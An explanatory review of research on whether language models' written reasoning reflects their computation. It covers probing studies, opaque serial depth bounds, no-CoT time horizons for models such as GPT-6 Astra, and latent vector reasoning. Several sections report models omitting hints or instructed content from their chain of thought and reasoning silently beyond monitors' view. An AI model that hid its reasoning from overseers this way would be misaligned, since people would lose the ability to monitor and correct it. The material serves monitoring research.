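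The simplest way to test whether an answer depends on a written step is to edit the step. Suppose a model is asked to find A, given A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and writes "B = 5". A researcher changes this to "B = 6" and lets the model continue. If it writes "A = 7", the answer depends on the step and is consistent with its content. If it writes "A = 6", the answer may not depend on the step, but the model may also have detected the error and recalculated B from the problem, which is still in its input.

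### Sums worked out in writing

A model could work out the answer while reading the problem and then write steps that merely lead up to it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using problems like the one above. They showed each model three solved examples, which taught it to copy out the equations, write the value of B, substitute it into the equation for A, and write the value of A. The models got nearly all the problems right. The researchers then trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each layer and token position, and tested the probes on sums they had not been trained on.

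| Value in Qwen2.5 7B | Best probe accuracy before the model writes | Best probe accuracy while it writes |
|---|---|---|
| B, which takes one addition | 50.5% | 100% |
| A, which takes two | 17.9% | over 97% |

Random guessing among ten digits would give 10% accuracy. The probes first passed 90% accuracy for B in the equation where the model writes B's value, and for A in the last equation. In both cases, accuracy rose a few tokens before the number appeared in the text. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, although the best accuracy for B before writing varied from 28.9% to 67.4%.

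So the models did some of the work on B without writing it out. To test whether they used that work, Kudo and colleagues patched in states from a run on a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time, while holding the preceding text fixed. Patching "B = 2 + 3" in the written reasoning affected the value that Qwen2.5 7B gave for B. Patching the same equation in the problem statement, where probes could read B about half the time, changed almost nothing. The early value of B therefore went mostly unused in this model. In most of the other model families, it had a weak effect.

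The final answer likewise depended on the states over the written steps and very little on those over the problem. It was most sensitive to the latest equation that stated a value it needed. One version of the task included a variable that the answer didn't require, and no probe read that variable with more than 44% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the answers rest on the written working, at least for problems that call for it. However, the researchers patched activations without changing the words. The activations at those positions normally reflect the words, but they can carry other information too, so the experiment doesn't show that the words describe everything the model computed there. The task also matters. Kudo and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Cox in which a probe could predict a model's answers to sports questions before the model had written any reasoning, but the same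 method worked poorly on a logical deduction task. Sports questions mostly require recall, so the model may have little left to work out by the time it starts to write.

A model can also make a mistake between computing a value and writing it. When Llama 3.2 3B gave a wrong value for B, the probes had often detected the right one at an earlier step.

### Idle steps and missing influences

The long reasoning that models write for harder problems seems to contain many steps that do little to determine the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an essay based on interviews with researchers, describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models on benchmark math questions. Between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on the answer, and cutting half of them barely hurt performance. Some of those steps may still have contributed. If a model works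 out a number and then checks it, removing either step could leave the answer unchanged because the other would be enough.

A result from Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University is harder to reconcile with the idea that the content of written reasoning matters. The lab replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant reasoning, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. A model the lab trained only on correct reasoning still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution. Earlier, in 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

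Kambhampati hypothesizes that the extra tokens help a model retrieve something close to the right answer from what it learned in training, much as mumbling can help a person remember. If so, the words themselves may matter little. This fits the results with irrelevant reasoning, but not the arithmetic study, where the answer depended on the number researchers inserted. Both kinds of processing probably occur, depending on the task and the model's training. The researchers interviewed for the essay accept that findings from small open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

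A chain of thought can also leave out something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested this by adding hints to prompts, and found that the reasoning did not always mention hints that changed the answer. For example, a model might answer B to a multiple-choice question, then switch to C when the researcher adds a note suggesting C. As Kudo and colleagues describe the test, the reasoning counts as faithful only if it refers to the hint and the model would not have given the hinted answer without it. If the reasoning never mentions the note, someone reading it cannot see what decided the answer.

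Even with such an omission, the model might need each written step to build a case for C. But an argument can look complete and still leave out the main cause of the model's answer, and editing the visible steps one by one would never reveal this.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute told models to omit specified content from their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the institute gave explicit instructions, the result doesn't show how often models omit things unprompted.

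### Opaque serial depth

How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down depends partly on how long a computation its architecture allows between written tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read.

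The researchers measure depth in small operations called gates rather than in layers, because an attention layer does more in sequence than a simple one and new architectures may not have clear layers. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. Gates that don't need each other's results can run at the same time, so together they add only one step to the depth. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at once and then their sums. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

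The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The last step in each hidden unit is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

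Another arrangement of gates might compute the same function in fewer steps. The formal definition therefore takes the shallowest one:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P\,\in\,C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over the circuits of gates that compute the function $f$, and $P$ over the paths from input to output in each circuit. A circuit's size can grow only polynomially with the network's number of weights. Without that limit, a giant lookup table like Block's would be permitted, and a long computation could count as a short one. Nobody can search all the permitted circuits, so researchers calculate the depth of one they know and report it as an upper bound.

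Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path of computation between points people can read. Suppose a small network with a depth of 9 steps runs three times, with each output serving as the next input. The whole computation is 27 steps long, but its opaque serial depth is only 9 if people can read each output, and 27 if they can't.

In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens. Attention also carries unreadable information from earlier positions to later ones, but never from a higher layer back to a lower one. A path that moves across many positions still has to climb through the layers only once, so it is no longer than one forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length:

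| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

For the largest model, the bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the bound. An automatic calculator, which takes seconds instead of hours, gives bounds about 28% higher.

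The figure of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B is not a count of reasoning steps, because many of the gates just add up the terms of large multiplications and a trained model may use little of the depth available to it. The numbers are more useful for comparing designs. Theory also gives some support to the idea that depth limits what a model can do without writing. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve efficiently, including certain planning problems, have no shallow circuits, so a model of limited depth would have to write down intermediate steps to solve large enough cases. The theory does not specify how large, so it can't be used to show that any particular exam question requires writing.

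### Choosing the readable points

The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a precise definition. They suggest two kinds of evidence that a point in the model's processing is readable. One is that people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information there. The other is that training pushed the model to produce human-like text there and gave it only weak incentives to do anything else. By the second standard, written reasoning could become less readable as developers train models harder to get right answers.

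In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a stricter rule that leaves less to judgment. A point counts as readable only if its outputs are tokens whose meanings the model first learned by imitating material such as text, code or images. The rule also bars developers from adding new kinds of output, such as vectors, or altering the model so that its tokens become a code for hidden states. A description from a natural language autoencoder would fail if the autoencoder had been strongly trained to encode an activation in it, even though the description looks like ordinary sentences. But a chain of thought still counts as readable if ordinary later training has made it illegible. Redwood accepts this because the rule lets people calculate a model's depth before training it.

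A J-lens reading of "spider" could count as a readable point inside the forward pass, but it would hardly reduce the opaque depth. The residual stream at that layer has thousands of other numbers, and as long as some path runs through them without passing through the "spider" state, the longest unreadable path stays about as long as before. Showing that the computation has to go through a readable state is much harder than finding one.

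For a standard transformer, Redwood gives the approximate formula

$$\text{depth} \approx L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 T\rceil + 17\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the length of the residual stream's list. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, so for a text of 1,024 tokens this gives 32 × (48 + 10 + 17) = 2,400. (Redwood defines gates more broadly, so its figures aren't comparable with the Gemma 3 bounds.) No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this scale, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

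Other designs could have much greater depth. If a model like Llama passed a vector instead of a token from each step to the next, 100 steps would have a depth of about 240,000. A looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, multiplies the depth by the number of loops.

### How much models can do without writing

Depth sets only an upper limit on what a model can do, so researchers also measure what trained models achieve. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks with tens of thousands of questions in subjects including mathematics, coding, puzzles and safety-related judgments. The models had to answer without any written reasoning.

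The researchers describe each model by its 50% time horizon, the time a person typically needs for a question that the model gets right half the time. To find it, they fit a curve that can be written as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a question, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is one half.

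GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, though the 95% interval ran from under 1 minute to 62 minutes. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691). The human times are a weak point, because people had solved only some of the questions and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times for many of the others. But a second measure, the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve a question, gave a similar doubling time of 437 days.

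Some of the questions test recall, so the horizon doesn't measure only silent reasoning, and it doesn't show whether models hide reasoning in practice. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough to decide whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably not enough to make complex long-term plans. They projected a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed the first figure within months. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put its no-CoT time horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks the researchers used, which left too few hard questions to show where its success rate drops. Fitting the curve only to one-word and other short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful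 upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes.

A reader of the post objected that nothing in the data justified this assumption. The researchers replied that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail at much longer ones. That seems right, but the result depends on how many imaginary benchmarks they add. With one, the median estimate is over an hour, and with twenty it can be as low as 13 minutes. The curve is also very flat, with Astra's chance of success falling from 80% on questions that take people 1.5 minutes to only about one in three on questions that take an hour.

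Comparing the two models on the same benchmarks avoids most of these problems:

| Benchmark, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number grids) | 3% | 15% |

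Astra had a different prompt that helped it answer immediately, but this is unlikely to explain gains of this size. The look-up task is especially relevant because each result determines where to look next, and Astra made no errors even with ten look-ups in a row. It must therefore be able to carry out a fairly long series of dependent steps without writing them down, whatever form its intermediate states take.

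AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports newer tests that suggest the same thing, though only for competition mathematics problems solved without written working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems that take them about 6 minutes.

Meaningless text can extend this ability a little. In the work that produced the September estimate, adding the numbers 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points. The extra tokens give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they hardly increase the depth of the computation, since information still can't return to lower layers. This may also be how strings of dots can replace a chain of thought. Filler doesn't always help. On a set of numerical questions about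 scheming, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14.2 points.

### Pretraining and architecture

Two models with the same depth can differ greatly in how much they do silently. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models reason better without writing when their base model, the version that has only learned to predict text, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

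$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to the actual token $x_i$ given all the tokens before it. A model that always assigns the actual token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always assigns it 0.5 has a perplexity of 2.

Models that predict text better are plausibly also better at reasoning without writing out the steps, because a model has to predict each token within one forward pass. If a textbook skips a step in a calculation, a model that can do the step silently will predict the next line better. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two abilities. If the correlation holds, the pretraining improvements that developers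 already want will also reduce how much their models need to write.

Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning. They found that reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) and training on text from other models can make it easier for a model to control what its reasoning shows. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring through the chain of thought to get harder as models improve.

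Architecture may have contributed to Astra's jump. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a press report that OpenAI built the model with a new design that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The reported design is a looped transformer, according to draganover. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth playing a significant part.

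### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models replace part of the written reasoning with vectors. In a method called Coconut, the model uses its final hidden state at one step directly as the input to the next, without choosing a token. The vector could keep several possibilities open at once, while a token keeps only one word. Many researchers assume that models use these vectors as a scratchpad. Two studies tested this by replacing the vectors and reached opposite results.

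In the first, researchers trained a version of Llama 3.2 1B to reason in six vector steps and to solve the same problems in words. They also trained its state after the vector reasoning to match its state after the written reasoning. On grade-school math problems, it got 36.7% right when it answered immediately, 41.6% with vector steps and 42.1% with written steps.

In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth, although most of the other words it produced made little sense. Across 1,000 problems built from 20 templates, the two intermediate values were readable even when the model got the answer wrong.

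Patching then showed that the model uses these values:

- When the researchers replaced the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems that had the same intermediate value, accuracy stayed the same.
- When the average came from problems with a different value, accuracy fell noticeably.
- When they put a particular new value into the fifth vector, the model gave the answer that fits this value more often than it did with a random vector. It did not do so very often, perhaps because the problem itself still pointed to the old answer.

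To remove that competing route, the researchers averaged away the numbers in the problem, after which the model got almost no answers right. Putting back the original vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from unrelated problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, while vectors with different values didn't improve accuracy at all. The answers therefore depend partly on the vectors, mainly through the intermediate values they represent.

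The second study is about chess. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained Qwen3-14B to explain positions and choose moves, then replaced the first two sections of each explanation with four vectors. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that required a legal move before it considered the move's quality. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%. Kshirsagar replaced the vectors in several ways, both before and after the reinforcement learning, and counted legal moves on the same 100 positions. (The baseline after training is 58% here because of small numerical differences between runs.)

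| Contents of the four vector positions | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the usual size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Replacing the vectors with an average taken from other boards made no difference, and neither did replacing them with random vectors. The average should have hurt performance if the vectors held conclusions about the board. In a larger test with 1,000 positions after the reinforcement learning, removing the vectors slightly reduced performance, but replacing their content still had no detectable effect. Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning helped mainly by shaping the model's weights during training, and that reinforcement learning made the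 model more robust to disturbed vectors without making it rely on their content.

Training never includes a vector of all zeros, so the collapse after the vectors were replaced with zeros shows only that the model can't process such a vector. A researcher who had run only this test would have concluded, without good evidence, that the model depends almost completely on its vectors.

The evidence that the content has no effect is stronger than the evidence about the weights. A version that reasoned in words reached 52% legal moves after the same kind of reinforcement learning. The vector stage may therefore have added something, but a difference of nine boards in 100 could be partly chance.

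The two studies don't really conflict, because they tested the vectors on very different tasks. Solving the math problems requires intermediate values such as 8 and 16, and training on written solutions encouraged the model to represent them. The chess model matched a strong engine's preferred move in only 9–10% of positions, which Kshirsagar notes is about what random legal moves would achieve. It may have done little reasoning about the board for its vectors to represent. A chess model that played well might use its vectors differently.

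Redwood's rule treats the vectors in both models as unreadable, although a simple lens could read two of them in the math model. That caution is reasonable for now, because the researchers who ran the math study suspect that the model's vectors were readable partly because it learned to reason in words at the same time. They also suspect that a model trained only by reinforcement learning might develop representations that tools like the logit lens can't read.
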